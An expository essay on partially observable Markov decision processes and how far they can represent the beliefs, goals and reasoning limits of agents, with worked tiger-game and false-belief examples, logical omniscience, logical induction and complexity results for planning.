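# Attributing beliefs and goals to agents with limited computation: what partially observable decision models can and cannot represent

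## What does a partially observable decision model say about an agent?

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that chooses actions one at a time when it can't see the state of the world directly and receives only noisy observations of it. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Operations researchers developed the model, and *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) reviewed their work for readers in artificial intelligence. Its opening example is a robot in an office building. The robot has a map, but it sometimes rolls too far and sometimes mistakes a corridor for a corner, so it has to act on an uncertain estimate of where it is.

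POMDPs are also useful outside engineering because they can make everyday explanations of behaviour exact. People ordinarily explain what someone does by what she believes and wants. For example, she took the umbrella because she expected rain and wanted to stay dry. A POMDP represents beliefs as probabilities and wants as rewards, and uses both to calculate an action. However, it assumes an idealised agent that revises its probabilities without error and finds the best plan however long the search takes.

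### The parts of the model

A POMDP has six parts:

- S, the set of states the world might be in.
- A, the set of actions open to the agent.
- Ω, the set of observations the agent might receive.
- T(s′ | s, a), the probability that the world moves to state s′ when the agent does a in state s.
- O(o | s′, a), the probability that the agent observes o when action a has led to state s′.
- R(s, a), the reward: a number for how good it is, by the agent's lights, to do a in state s.

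The agent tries to maximize its expected total reward. In problems without a fixed end, modellers usually add a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes rewards count less the later they come. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or a probability for each possible action, for every history of observations and actions.

The model does not separate actions that change the world from actions that only inform the agent, which Kaelbling and colleagues consider an important feature. Most actions do some of both. A robot that stops to ask the way gets directions but loses time, and if it drives into a wall, it learns that the corridor is a dead end. The agent weighs both effects in a single sum of expected rewards.

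### How the belief state changes

The agent never sees s. What it has is a belief state b, which assigns a probability b(s) to every possible state. After doing a and observing o, it moves to a new belief state b′ by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The agent computes the right-hand side for every s′ and divides by the total so that the new probabilities add up to 1. Repeating this update after each action and observation is called Bayesian filtering. The sum on the right is a prediction of the new state from the old probabilities and the action. The factor in front is a correction that gives more weight to states that make the actual observation likely.

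Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with a corridor of four squares, where the third is the goal and the other three look alike. A move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent one square west. If a wall blocks the way, the agent stays put. Suppose the agent begins with a probability of one third on each of the three ordinary squares, moves east and does not see the goal. Its probabilities for the four squares become 0.100, 0.450, 0 and 0.450. If it moves east again and still does not see the goal, they become 0.100, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. The agent is now fairly sure that it is at the east end, even though it has seen only squares that look alike.

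In this example, an agent that corrected its belief without first predicting would stay at one third for each position forever, since a blank square fits all three equally well. Leaving out the prediction is an easy mistake to make. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) report in *Belief-State Engine* that an earlier version of their algorithm did so.

### Why the belief state is enough

A policy can depend on the agent's entire history, which grows with every step, but an optimal policy doesn't have to. Suppose two histories lead to the same belief state b. The expected reward for taking action a next is Σₛ b(s)R(s, a) after either history. The probability of each next observation also depends only on b and a, and the next belief state depends only on b, a and that observation. Any plan for the remaining steps therefore has the same expected value after either history, so the same plans are best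 after both. Statisticians call a summary of the history with this property, such as the belief state, a sufficient statistic.

The hidden-state problem thus turns into an ordinary decision problem in which the "state" is b, and the agent always knows b. Its optimal value V satisfies

V(b) = maxₐ [ Σₛ b(s)R(s, a) + γ Σₒ Pr(o | b, a) V(b′) ]

where b′ is the belief state that follows from b, a and o. The best action at b is whichever a attains the maximum. Where two actions tie, the agent may pick between them in any way it likes, even by some irrelevant detail of its history, and lose nothing. So an optimal policy can always take the form of a function of the belief state, though not every optimal policy has that form.

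### The tiger problem

The standard small example, also from Kaelbling and colleagues, has two closed doors with a tiger behind one of them. The agent receives a reward of 10 for opening the safe door and −100 for opening the tiger's door. It may listen first, with a reward of −1 each time, and it hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. In the version solved here, the agent plays once, without discounting. It may listen as often as it likes but must end by opening a door.

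Listening doesn't move the tiger, so the prediction step leaves the belief state unchanged and only the correction step updates it. Each sound from the left multiplies the odds that the tiger is on the left by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.67, and each sound from the right divides them by the same number, so opposite sounds cancel. The belief state therefore depends only on the lead, meaning how many more sounds have come from one side than from the other. An agent that has heard left, right, left, left has the same belief state as one that has heard left, left.

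If p is the probability that the tiger is on the favoured side, opening the other door is worth 10p − 100(1 − p), or 110p − 100. This is positive only when p exceeds 10/11, about 0.91, and it takes two sounds to raise p that high. Even then, listening again may be worth more than opening the door.

| Lead | Belief that the tiger is on the favoured side | Value of opening the other door now | Value of listening and then acting optimally |
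|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | −45.00 | 5.16 |
| 1 | 0.850 | −6.50 | 6.16 |
| 2 | 0.970 | 6.68 | 7.84 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 9.40 | 8.58 |

At a lead of three, opening is worth 9.40. Listening for another sound first lowers the total reward by 1, and opening would then yield at most 10, even with complete certainty, for a net of at most 9. The agent should therefore open, and the same argument holds for any larger lead.

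At a lead of two, the next sound agrees with the earlier ones with probability 0.829 and brings the agent to a lead of three. With probability 0.171 it disagrees and sends the agent back to a lead of one. Writing V₀, V₁ and V₂ for the value of listening on at each lead until the lead reaches three,

V₂ = −1 + 0.829 × 9.40 + 0.171 × V₁
V₁ = −1 + 0.745 × V₂ + 0.255 × V₀
V₀ = −1 + V₁

The solution is V₀ = 5.16, V₁ = 6.16 and V₂ = 7.84. Each is larger than the value of opening a door at the same lead, so the exact optimum is to keep listening until the lead reaches three. An agent that follows this policy listens a little over four times on average and meets the tiger in about one game in 183. If it instead stops at a lead of two, it meets the tiger in about one game in 33, and its expected value for the whole game is 3.99 rather than 5.16.

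Kaelbling and colleagues get a different answer, a lead of two, because they solve a different problem. The doors, the payoffs and the agent's hearing are the same, but the game starts again after every door, with the tiger behind a new random one, and the agent plays on indefinitely with discounting. Waiting for another sound therefore also delays the next chance to win 10. Without discounting, opening at a lead of two earns about 1.08 per step in the repeated game, and opening at a lead of three earns about 0.98.

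The example also shows that the model places separate requirements on belief and choice. Chattopadhayay and Halder separated the two in an experiment with GPT-4o, an older language model. A program did the filtering exactly and passed only the probabilities to GPT-4o, which chose the action. GPT-4o opened the safe door in 38 of 40 games, compared with 32 of 40 when it saw only the latest sound. In a further run of 25 games with exact probabilities, it still opened the tiger's door four times. The samples are small, but four in 25 is far more than one in 183, and the filter was not at fault, since the language model had the right beliefs but opened a door too soon.

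### From planning to attribution

So far we have started with a problem and derived the behaviour from it. An observer (the person or system attributing beliefs and goals) starts with the behaviour and asks which beliefs and goals would make it optimal. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) assumes that the observer knows the system's full policy, which specifies how it would respond to any series of inputs, including inputs it never receives. The observer then looks for an environment and a goal for which that policy is optimal. There is usually more than one such pair, which McGregor and colleagues consider an advantage because it lets the observer choose how to interpret the system.

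The idea behind this comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who called it the intentional stance. One can predict an object's behaviour from its physical make-up, or from what its designer built it to do, as most people do with their computers. One can also treat it as a rational agent. The essay *Grokking the Intentional Stance* quotes Dennett's instructions for this third method. The observer works out which beliefs the object "ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose", works out its desires in the same way, and predicts that it will do what would satisfy those desires if those beliefs were true. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour this method predicts well is a believer in the full sense of the word. The "ought" is essential because it makes the attribution normative, in that the observer ascribes the beliefs and goals under which the agent would be behaving as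 it should. In a POMDP, behaving as it should means updating beliefs by Bayes' rule and maximising expected reward.

A belief that an agent ought to have may still be false, so the observer has to distinguish two environments. The real environment produces the agent's observations and the consequences of its actions. The attributed environment is the world as the observer says the agent takes it to be, with its own states and its own T and O. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, insist on this distinction. They require an interpretation to be consistent, meaning that the attributed beliefs change as Bayes' rule prescribes and the actions are optimal given those beliefs. The attributed model need not be correct, and its hidden states need not correspond to anything real.

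Suppose an agent in the one-shot tiger game waits for a lead of three and then opens. This policy is exactly right if its hearing is 85% reliable, but suppose poor acoustics make it only 65% reliable. At a lead of three, the agent's belief state still gives 0.995 to the favoured side, while the true probability is about 0.865. The agent therefore expects to gain 9.40 by opening, but it actually loses about 4.9 on average. The observer can say without contradiction that the agent reasons perfectly and is mistaken about how reliable its hearing is. Kaelbling and colleagues did not need this distinction because they build the agent's filter from a correct model of the world. They point out that the expected reward computed from the belief state is the true expected reward because the model is correct.

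The same freedom lets the model explain some behaviour that looks like a blunder. An agent that opens at a lead of two in a game it will play only once forgoes some of the payoff it could have had. But if the agent takes the game to be the repeated one, opening there is the right choice in its attributed environment.

### An agent with limited powers

Herbert Simon was concerned with limits on reasoning itself, rather than with perfect reasoning about a mistaken picture of the world. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) describes the "economic man" of standard theory, who has ample knowledge, stable preferences and the skill to compute which option ranks highest. Simon saw no evidence that people carry out such computations in choices of any complexity. He proposed replacing this "global rationality" with a kind that fits the information and computing capacity organisms really have,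 which he later called bounded rationality. He argued that part of what a theorist calls the environment may lie inside the organism. An animal's capacity to compute may restrict its choices, just as its top speed restricts what it can do.

Simon's best-known simplification is to sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones and to stop searching when a satisfactory option turns up. A man selling his house settles on $15,000 as an acceptable price and takes the first offer that beats it. Simon estimated that eight moves by each side in chess allow about 10²⁴ lines of play. In two positions that he tried himself, a search for clearly won positions cut these to fewer than 100. He acknowledged choosing such procedures on the basis of "casual empiricism" and did not claim that people use them all the time.

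In the tiger game, an agent of this kind might decide beforehand to open a door once its belief state gives more than 95% probability to the tiger being behind the other one. It would then open a door after hearing the tiger two more times on one side than on the other, without calculating the value of listening again. This is one of several reasons why an agent may open too early, and it applies here even though the agent filters correctly and has a correct model of the game.

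## Which limits of thought can the standard model represent?

An agent that opens a door as soon as it is 95% sure has the right beliefs about the tiger but acts too early. To model its behaviour as optimal, an observer has to attribute something false to it, and a POMDP has only a few components that can hold a false attribution. These components can represent some mistakes well, but can represent others only if the observer misdescribes them.

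### Mistakes that fit

Anna puts her keys in the cupboard and goes out. While she is away, her flatmate moves them to the drawer. She comes back, wants her keys and opens the cupboard. Developmental psychologists have used stories like this since Wimmer and Perner (1983) to test whether children understand that people can act on false beliefs.

As a POMDP, the story has two states, one with the keys in the cupboard and one with the keys in the drawer. Anna gets a reward of 10 for finding them and −1 for each search. Suppose she correctly believes that her flatmate moves things on one outing in fifty. When she returns, her belief state assigns probability 0.98 to the cupboard, so she looks there first. Every component of her model is correct, but she is wrong this time because she did not observe the move.

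Small changes to the story put the mistake in a particular component.

| Source of the mistake | Component | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Observations (Ω and O) | Outside the flat, Anna observes the same thing whether or not the keys move |
| False starting belief | Initial belief state | A friend has wrongly told a visitor that the keys are in the cupboard |
| Wrong idea of how the world changes | T | Anna thinks her flatmate moves things on one outing in fifty, but he does it on most of them |
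| Wrong idea of how reliable the senses are | O | Anna thinks she often overlooks things, but she never does |

The table doesn't always give a unique diagnosis. If Anna underestimates how restless her flatmate is, an observer who starts the model when Anna leaves will put the error in T, but one who starts it when Anna returns will put it in her initial belief state.

Anna may search the same place twice if she misjudges how reliably she spots her keys. Suppose she believes that each time she looks in the right place, she has an independent one-in-twenty chance of overlooking them. After she finds the cupboard empty, her probability that the keys are in the drawer rises from 0.02 to only 0.02/(0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05), or 0.29. Given her beliefs, it is sensible to search the cupboard again. After a second empty look, the probability rises to 0.89, and she tries the drawer.

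The one restriction is that the attributed model has to give at least a small probability to whatever the agent actually observes. If it gives an observation probability zero and the agent then makes that observation, Bayes' rule divides by zero and yields no new belief state. The observer therefore can't say that Anna was certain nobody would move her keys, was also certain that her eyes were reliable, and then found the cupboard empty.

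Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, model how people explain one another's behaviour using a POMDP in which the agent's beliefs may be false. In their opening example, Harold walks to the campus library on a Sunday and finds it locked. He may have wanted a book and thought the library was open, been almost sure it was closed but needed the book badly enough to try anyway, or only wanted to return a book through the night drop box. Each explanation combines a belief state with a reward function. The model also includes observation noise, so it can represent a simple kind of inattention in which the agent fails to notice something in plain view.

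### Mistakes that don't fit

In the one-shot tiger game at a lead of two, the agent correctly assigns probability 0.970 to the tiger being on the favoured side, and it knows the payoffs and the reliability of its hearing. Opening is worth 6.68 and listening is worth 7.84, but the agent opens before it has finished working out the value of listening. No component of its model is wrong. The value 7.84 is not a component but follows from the components, and the model treats everything that follows from them as already available to the agent.

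The observer can still say that the agent believes it is playing the repeated game, but the agent actually understood the game and stopped calculating too soon. The difference matters for prediction because more time to think would help an agent that stopped too soon, while an agent that misunderstood the game needs a clearer statement of the rules.

Forgetting raises a similar problem. Bayesian filtering carries the effect of every sound forward, so two agreeing sounds give a probability of 0.970 that the tiger is behind the door they indicate. For an agent that remembers only the latest sound, the probability is 0.85. The observer can reproduce this number by supposing that the agent thinks the tiger picks a new door at random before each sound, which would make old sounds uninformative. Either way, the agent does best to listen once and open a door, for an expected total of −7.50. The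 two explanations differ in how much reward the agent should give up for pencil and paper. An agent that knows it forgets should give up as much as 12.66, since a written record would raise its expected total to 5.16, while an agent that thinks the tiger moves should give up nothing.

An agent can also remember everything and still fail to draw a consequence. McGregor and colleagues give the example of someone who believes that there are seven biscuits in a jar but doesn't believe that the square of their number is 49. In a POMDP, the state might be the number of biscuits, n. Suppose the belief state gives 0.9 to n = 7. The probability that n² = 49 is the sum of b(n) over every n whose square is 49. The only such n is 7, so this probability is also 0.9. Because the two sentences are true in the same state, the model can't represent an agent that believes one more strongly than the other.

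McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not account for patterns of delay and error. When they attribute a belief to an agent, they claim only that the agent behaves consistently with it, and they make no claim about how the agent thinks. They suspect that accounting for these patterns would take significant additional formal machinery.

### Savage's bet on a digit of π

The general assumption behind the biscuit example is logical omniscience, meaning that the agent knows every logical consequence of what it believes. This assumption comes from probability theory and affects far more than POMDPs. A logical truth holds in every state, so its probability is Σₛ b(s), which is 1. If A implies B, then B holds in every state where A holds, so B is at least as probable as A.

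In *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967), the statistician Leonard Savage noted that someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π must compute the digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation costs more than the prize. He asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking or whether that would lead to paradox.

Suppose a ticket costs $2 and pays $10 if a particular digit of π is a 7, and computing the digit would take $3 worth of effort. An agent that hasn't computed the digit would naturally give it a one in ten chance of being a 7. The ticket is then worth $1, which is less than its price. Computing the digit first gives a one in ten chance of an $8 profit, which is worth 80 cents and doesn't cover the effort, so the agent should decline the ticket without computing the digit. But this argument depends on a probability of 0.1, which is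 not permitted in the theory because the definition of π determines whether the digit is a 7, so the probability must be 0 or 1.

In *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*, Ian Hacking (1967) proposed replacing logical possibility with what is possible as far as the person knows. On this view, you need to give a logical truth probability 1 only if you know it is one, and you need to respect an implication only if you know it holds. So you may give 0.1 to the digit until you compute it, and someone who hasn't worked out 7² may treat the two sentences about the biscuits differently.

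The proposal also weakens a standard argument for the probability axioms. According to this argument, anyone whose probabilities break the axioms will accept a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. But if a bettor breaks the axioms only because she doesn't know some logical fact, the bets may look good to her. The bookmaker profits by knowing more mathematics than she does, and her not knowing it isn't irrational.

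Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) object in *Logical Induction* that relaxing the axioms as Hacking proposes gives little guidance on which probabilities to assign before the implication is proven. A bettor may give 0.1 to each digit, but she may also give 0.9 to the 7 and divide the rest among the other digits. An observer who adopts the proposal has to attribute knowledge of particular logical facts to the agent, in addition to beliefs and goals.

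### Prices for unproved statements

Garrabrant and colleagues keep the idea of the Dutch book but limit the bookmaker's computing power. They treat the agent's probabilities as prices in a market, where a share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. A price of 10 cents means a probability of 0.1. A slow theorem prover adds to a list of proven statements day by day.

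The traders in this market are computer programs that buy and sell at the agent's prices. Each must compute its trades for day n in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded, where "possible" means consistent with the statements proven so far. An agent is a logical inductor if no such trader exploits its prices.

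If the price of a statement swung below 40 cents and back above 60 cents forever, a trader could buy at the low price and sell at the high one, making at least 20 cents each time without ever holding more than one share. A logical inductor's prices must therefore settle down. Similarly, if the prices of a statement and its negation kept adding up to only 80 cents, a trader could buy one share of each and end up with a dollar, without knowing what the statement is about.

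*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account, describes the criterion's consequences. In the limit, the prices obey the laws of probability, provable statements get probability 1, and statements that the background theory can neither prove nor refute keep a probability strictly between 0 and 1.

The criterion also constrains prices before they converge. If an efficient program generates an endless series of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1 as n grows, even if it is proved much later. If no efficient method predicts the late digits of π, the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" on day n approaches 10 cents. This justifies the natural answer to Savage's question about the digit, at least for digits far enough along.

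Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists, but they say that logical inductors are "not intended for practical use". The one they construct is extremely slow and has no procedure for deciding what to think about. They also prove that no computable function gives, for every provable statement, a day after which its price stays close to $1. A program could use such a function to decide whether any given statement is provable, which no program can do.

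A logical inductor also remains a logical inductor if its prices are changed on any finite number of days, which is a bigger problem for an observer who wants to predict a particular agent's next choice. An agent that priced a digit at 90 cents this morning for no reason may still satisfy the criterion, and so may an agent with any other finite record of prices.

### Treating a calculation as an observation

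An observer who wants to predict Savage's bettor can stay closer to the POMDP. The observer makes the digit part of the state, with a probability of 0.1 for each of its ten possible values, and adds a "compute" action that costs $3 and leads to an observation of the digit. Computing then works like listening for the tiger.

With the $10 prize, the best policy is still to walk away. If the ticket costs $20 and the prize is $100, the bettor should compute first, because doing so gains 0.1 × $80 − $3 = $5 on average, while buying without computing loses $10. When the ticket costs a fifth of the prize, computing is worthwhile if the prize exceeds $37.50.

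In this model, thinking carries a penalty, more thinking is worthwhile when more is at stake, and the observation probabilities can allow for arithmetic errors. However, nine of the ten values in the enlarged state space are impossible. The model works only because the observer leaves out the definition of π and treats the digit as a brute fact, like the position of the tiger. If the definition were included, only one value would remain, with probability 1.

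Cutting the logical connections does no harm for a single digit, but if an agent does any reasoning of its own, the observer has to decide which connections to cut. For example, if someone hasn't worked out that 7² is 49, the observer must decide whether she can also doubt that 7 × 7 is 49, or that seven rows of seven biscuits make 49. If the observer cuts all these connections, learning one answer tells her nothing about the others, but keeping them all makes her logically omniscient again.

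This repair is even harder in the tiger game. At a lead of two, the agent would have to give some probability to listening being worth less than 6.68, even though its own beliefs about the sounds and payoffs imply that it is worth 7.84. Even where the repair works, the agent still solves the enlarged problem perfectly, including whether a calculation is worth doing.

### Adding noise to choice

Another common repair keeps the agent's beliefs and calculations perfect and makes only its choices unreliable:

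P(a | b) ∝ exp(β Q(b, a))

Here Q(b, a) is the expected total reward from doing a at belief state b and acting optimally afterwards. The parameter β ≥ 0 controls how reliably the agent picks the best action. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it gets closer to always choosing the best action. If two actions differ in value by Δ, the agent picks the worse one with probability 1/(1 + exp(βΔ)). Some theorists derive the formula from a cost of information, but Baker and colleagues use it because agents tend to follow the optimal policy but don't always do so.

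The noise is useful to an observer because without it, a single suboptimal step would rule out an otherwise good explanation. Baker and colleagues showed people 78 animations of a student walking across a campus to find lunch, cut off at various points. In five of them, the student takes the longer way round a building to see what is behind it. No belief or desire in their model makes that the best choice, but with noise the model still gives such a walk a small probability.

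The formula has a serious fault as an account of why agents make mistakes, though, because its error rates depend on differences in value but not on the difficulty of the problem. Suppose a person can win $1 by saying whether 2 + 2 is 4 or 5, and another $1 by saying within five seconds whether 8,633 is prime. The difference in value between a right and a wrong answer is $1 in both cases, so at β = 2 the formula predicts a 12% error rate for both. Yet almost every adult would get the sum right, and few could work out in five seconds that 8,633 is 89 × 97.

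Raising the prize for the question about primes to $10 lowers the predicted error rate to about two in a billion, even though people have no more time and know no more arithmetic than before. An observer can avoid this prediction by giving each question its own β, high for the sum and close to zero for the prime. But then β only measures how often people get that question wrong, and the observer can't use it to predict errors on a new question.

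In the tiger game, the formula even predicts more errors on the easier decision. Finding the right action takes one line of arithmetic at a lead of three, but a system of three equations at a lead of two. At β = 1, the formula gives an error rate of 31% at a lead of three and 24% at a lead of two, because the values are closer together at a lead of three.

The formula also cannot represent a consistent mistake, because it never makes a worse action more probable than a better one, whatever the value of β. Opening is the worse action at a lead of two, so the formula always gives it a probability below 50%. But the agent that opens once it is 95% sure opens every time at that lead.

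## How hard is it to compute what the model prescribes?

In the one-shot tiger game, an agent can avoid opening a door too early by solving three equations. Few problems are this easy, because the number of possible plans grows very fast.

In the repeated game, the agent has three actions (listen, open left, open right) and hears one of two sounds after each. A three-step plan specifies a first action, a second action for each sound that might follow, and a third for each of the four possible pairs of sounds. That makes seven choices among three actions, so there are 3⁷ = 2,187 plans. A five-step plan contains 31 choices, so there are 3³¹ ≈ 6 × 10¹⁴ plans. The number of ten-step plans has 489 digits.

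The agent can avoid comparing them all by working backwards from the last step and storing one best action for each belief state it might be in. Before its fifth action, the lead is at most four in either direction, so there are at most nine belief states to consider.

This shortcut works because many histories lead to the same belief state. In other problems, every history may lead to a different one, and the number of histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, explain this "curse of history" and a second curse that arises when the agent rounds its probabilities to avoid the first. The number of possible rounded belief states grows rapidly with the number of hidden states. If the agent rounds to multiples of 0.1, there are 11 possible belief states for two hidden states, 92,378 for ten, and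 about 63 billion for fifty.

### The worst case

Complexity theory studies how the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with its size. A problem is in P if some program solves every instance in polynomial time. It is in NP if a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, and in PSPACE if a program can solve it with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it. Nobody has proved that P differs from NP or PSPACE, but most computer scientists believe that it does.

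Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that planning in a POMDP for a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete. If the agent receives no observations, the problem is NP-complete.

A POMDP can be hard to solve even when it has few states. Suppose a host is cooking for one guest, who could be any of 200 people, and she won't find out which. Each person has three conditions, such as having fish, having no garlic or having wine, and will be content if the dinner meets at least one of them. The host decides whether to include each of 50 items, one at a time, and loses 1 if the guest is disappointed. This POMDP needs only about 20,000 states, which record who is coming, how many items she has settled and whether the dinner already meets one of the guest's conditions. But her expected loss is zero only if the dinner would content all 200 people,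 and there are 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, possible dinners. She can quickly check whether a given dinner would content everyone, but finding one that would amounts to solving 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem.

Now suppose the shop picks every second item at random, and the host sees each pick before she makes her next choice. She needs a plan that covers all 2²⁵ (about 34 million) combinations the shop might send and satisfies every possible guest in each case. Puzzles of this second kind are PSPACE-complete, and the plan may be too long to write down.

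Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* that better information can make planning harder.

| What the agent observes | Exact planning for a fixed number of steps |
|---|---|
| The state, at every step | In P |
| Nothing informative | NP-complete |
| The state at random moments, and otherwise nothing | NP-complete |
| Noisy signals, with some chance of seeing the state | PSPACE-complete |
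| Noisy signals of any kind | PSPACE-complete |

An agent that observes nothing needs only a list of actions, while one that receives noisy signals needs a response to every possible sequence of signals. An occasional clear view of the state doesn't help in the fourth case, because that view might never come and an exactly optimal policy must also choose the right actions when it doesn't.

Limiting the agent's memory leaves it fewer policies and makes the problem easier, but finding the best policy is still hard. Deciding whether some policy that depends only on the latest observation earns a positive reward is NP-complete, as Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2011) note in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* considers policies with short descriptions. Finding the best of these falls in a class between NP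 and PSPACE, and part of the difficulty is evaluating a given policy.

*On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003) proves that, for problems without a fixed end, whether some policy earns more than a given amount is undecidable, meaning that no program answers the question correctly in every case. This matters less with discounting, because a program can still compute the optimal value to any desired accuracy. If γ is 0.95 and no reward or penalty exceeds 100, everything after the first 149 steps changes the total by less than 1.

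The problem is harder when an agent only wants to reach a goal eventually, however long it takes. Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*, explain that no program can estimate every such agent's best chance of success to within a third. They also find that a program can estimate the chance to any precision if an agent that once knew the state could always keep track of it from its own actions and observations. The one-shot tiger game meets this condition because the tiger stays where it is.

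Settling for a nearly optimal policy doesn't help in general either. Lusena and colleagues show that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the best possible reward unless P equals PSPACE. An algorithm that guaranteed at least 1% of the best reward, for example, would have to find a policy with positive reward whenever one exists. It could therefore be used to decide whether one exists, which is a PSPACE-complete problem.

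In all these results, the size of a problem is the size of a full table of its states. A world described by 30 yes-or-no facts has a short description but more than a billion states. Lusena and colleagues show that for problems described this compactly, finding a nearly optimal policy is EXP-hard, even for an agent that sees everything. EXP is the class of problems solvable in exponential time. Since P and EXP are known to differ, no polynomial-time method exists for this case, whether or not P equals PSPACE.

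### When observations are informative

In the dinner puzzle, the host learns nothing about who is coming. In *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) noticed that the classic NP-hardness proof relies on agents who, like the host, learn nothing, and asked what happens if every observation is at least somewhat informative.

The observability condition requires that if two belief states differ by some amount, the predictions they imply about the next observation differ by at least a fixed fraction γ of that amount. (This γ is separate from the discount factor.) In the tiger game with 85% reliable hearing, an agent that assigns a probability of 0.6 to the tiger being behind the left door expects to hear it on the left 57% of the time, and an agent that assigns 0.5 expects this 50% of the time. A difference of 0.10 in belief becomes a difference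 of 0.07 in prediction, so γ is 0.7 while the agent listens. With 65% reliable hearing, γ falls to 0.3.

When γ is well above zero, two agents that start with different beliefs but receive the same observations soon agree. An agent can therefore forget its distant past and still plan almost optimally. Golowich and colleagues use this to find nearly optimal policies in quasi-polynomial time, which grows roughly like n raised to the power log n. For n = 1,000, that is about 10³⁰ steps, which is still slow but far fewer than the roughly 10³⁰¹ steps of an algorithm that takes 2ⁿ. The exponent in their bound is also proportional to 1/γ⁴, so halving γ makes the exponent sixteen times as large.

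Dobson and colleagues obtain quasi-polynomial time from a weaker condition. A POMDP is ρ-decodable if someone who saw only the current observation could guess the state correctly with probability at least ρ, whatever the state is. In the tiger game, the guesser names the side the sound came from, and ρ is 0.85. Even if ρ is only 0.5, the chance that ten guesses in a row are all wrong is about one in a thousand. The planner doesn't know which guesses were right, but it can track the probability that each recent guess was the last correct one, and these probabilities are a good enough summary of the past. Random guessing among S states achieves ρ = 1/S, so the condition only helps if ρ stays well above that in large problems. The best ρ is easy to compute, whereas the best γ for observability is NP-hard to compute.

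### How practical solvers manage

Engineers usually proceed without a guarantee, and many solvers save work by ignoring belief states that the agent will never have. An agent that starts the tiger game at 0.5 and listens can reach 0.85, 0.970 and 0.995, but never 0.6. *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs* (Pineau, Gordon and Thrun, 2011) presents point-based value iteration, which computes values only at selected belief states. This works because the value of a fixed plan changes smoothly with belief, so a plan that is best at one belief state is nearly best at those close by. Opening a door, for example, is worth 110p − 100. With discounting, the error depends on how densely the selected points cover the belief states that the agent can reach.

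Silver and Veness (2010), in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*, go further and plan only from the agent's current belief state. Their program, POMCP, draws a possible state at random, simulates one possible future from it and records the total reward. It repeats this many times and stores the average rewards in a tree of possible actions and observations, giving more runs to the branches that look promising. Then it takes the action with the highest average reward. It represents the belief state by a collection of sampled states, so it never has to list every possible state. Silver and Veness tested it on a version of Battleship with about 10¹⁸ states and a version of Pac-Man with about 10⁵⁶.

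Success on these games is consistent with the hardness results because, as Dobson and colleagues point out, none of the practical algorithms guarantees both good policies and a running time that is less than exponential.

QMDP, a simpler method that Chattopadhayay and Halder used as a comparison, can match the optimal policy in one problem and fail in a similar one. It values each action as if the agent will see the true state after taking it. In the one-shot tiger game, it therefore values listening at −1 + 10 = 9, whatever the agent believes. Opening is worth more than 9 only when p exceeds 0.991, so QMDP listens until the lead is three, as the optimal policy does. But suppose the agent could also wait, which has a reward of −0.5 and provides no information. QMDP values waiting at 9.5 because it assumes the tiger's location will be revealed either way, so the agent waits forever.

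### Does intractability count against the model?

When a problem is hard to compute, an engineer can buy a faster computer or accept a worse plan. The difficulty is more serious for someone who claims that people or animals behave as the model prescribes. In *The Tractable Cognition Thesis* (2008), the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij argued that a theory of a mental capacity must describe something that a mind could compute with the time and resources it has. A theory that people plan optimally in every kind of POMDP fails this test.

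For many Bayesian models, approximating the answer is intractable too, as Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and van Rooij showed in *Bayesian Intractability Is Not an Ailment That Approximation Can Cure* (2011). Saying that people approximate the answer therefore explains nothing until the theorist specifies how close the approximation has to be and under which conditions a mind could find it. Their paper is about probabilistic inference, but the result of Lusena and colleagues creates the same difficulty for the claim that people only approximate the optimal plan.

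Defenders of the model can reply that the hardness results concern worst cases, which may be rare in ordinary life. Few hosts, for example, have to please 200 people with awkwardly overlapping tastes. Lusena and colleagues themselves say that existing algorithms are both fast and close to optimal for many POMDPs. This is a good reply for a particular task, since we can check whether that task is easy. But anyone defending the model as a general theory of planning also has to say which tasks are easy, and defining them as the ones people do well would be circular.

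Van Rooij proposes restricting the inputs. A calculation that takes 2ᵏ × n steps is manageable for large n as long as k stays small. With n = 1,000, it takes 32,000 steps for k = 5 but about 10¹⁵ for k = 40. A theorist can then claim that people solve the problem only when k is small, and predict that they will struggle when k is large. Decodability is a similar restriction, although quasi-polynomial time is still too slow for a brain facing a large problem.

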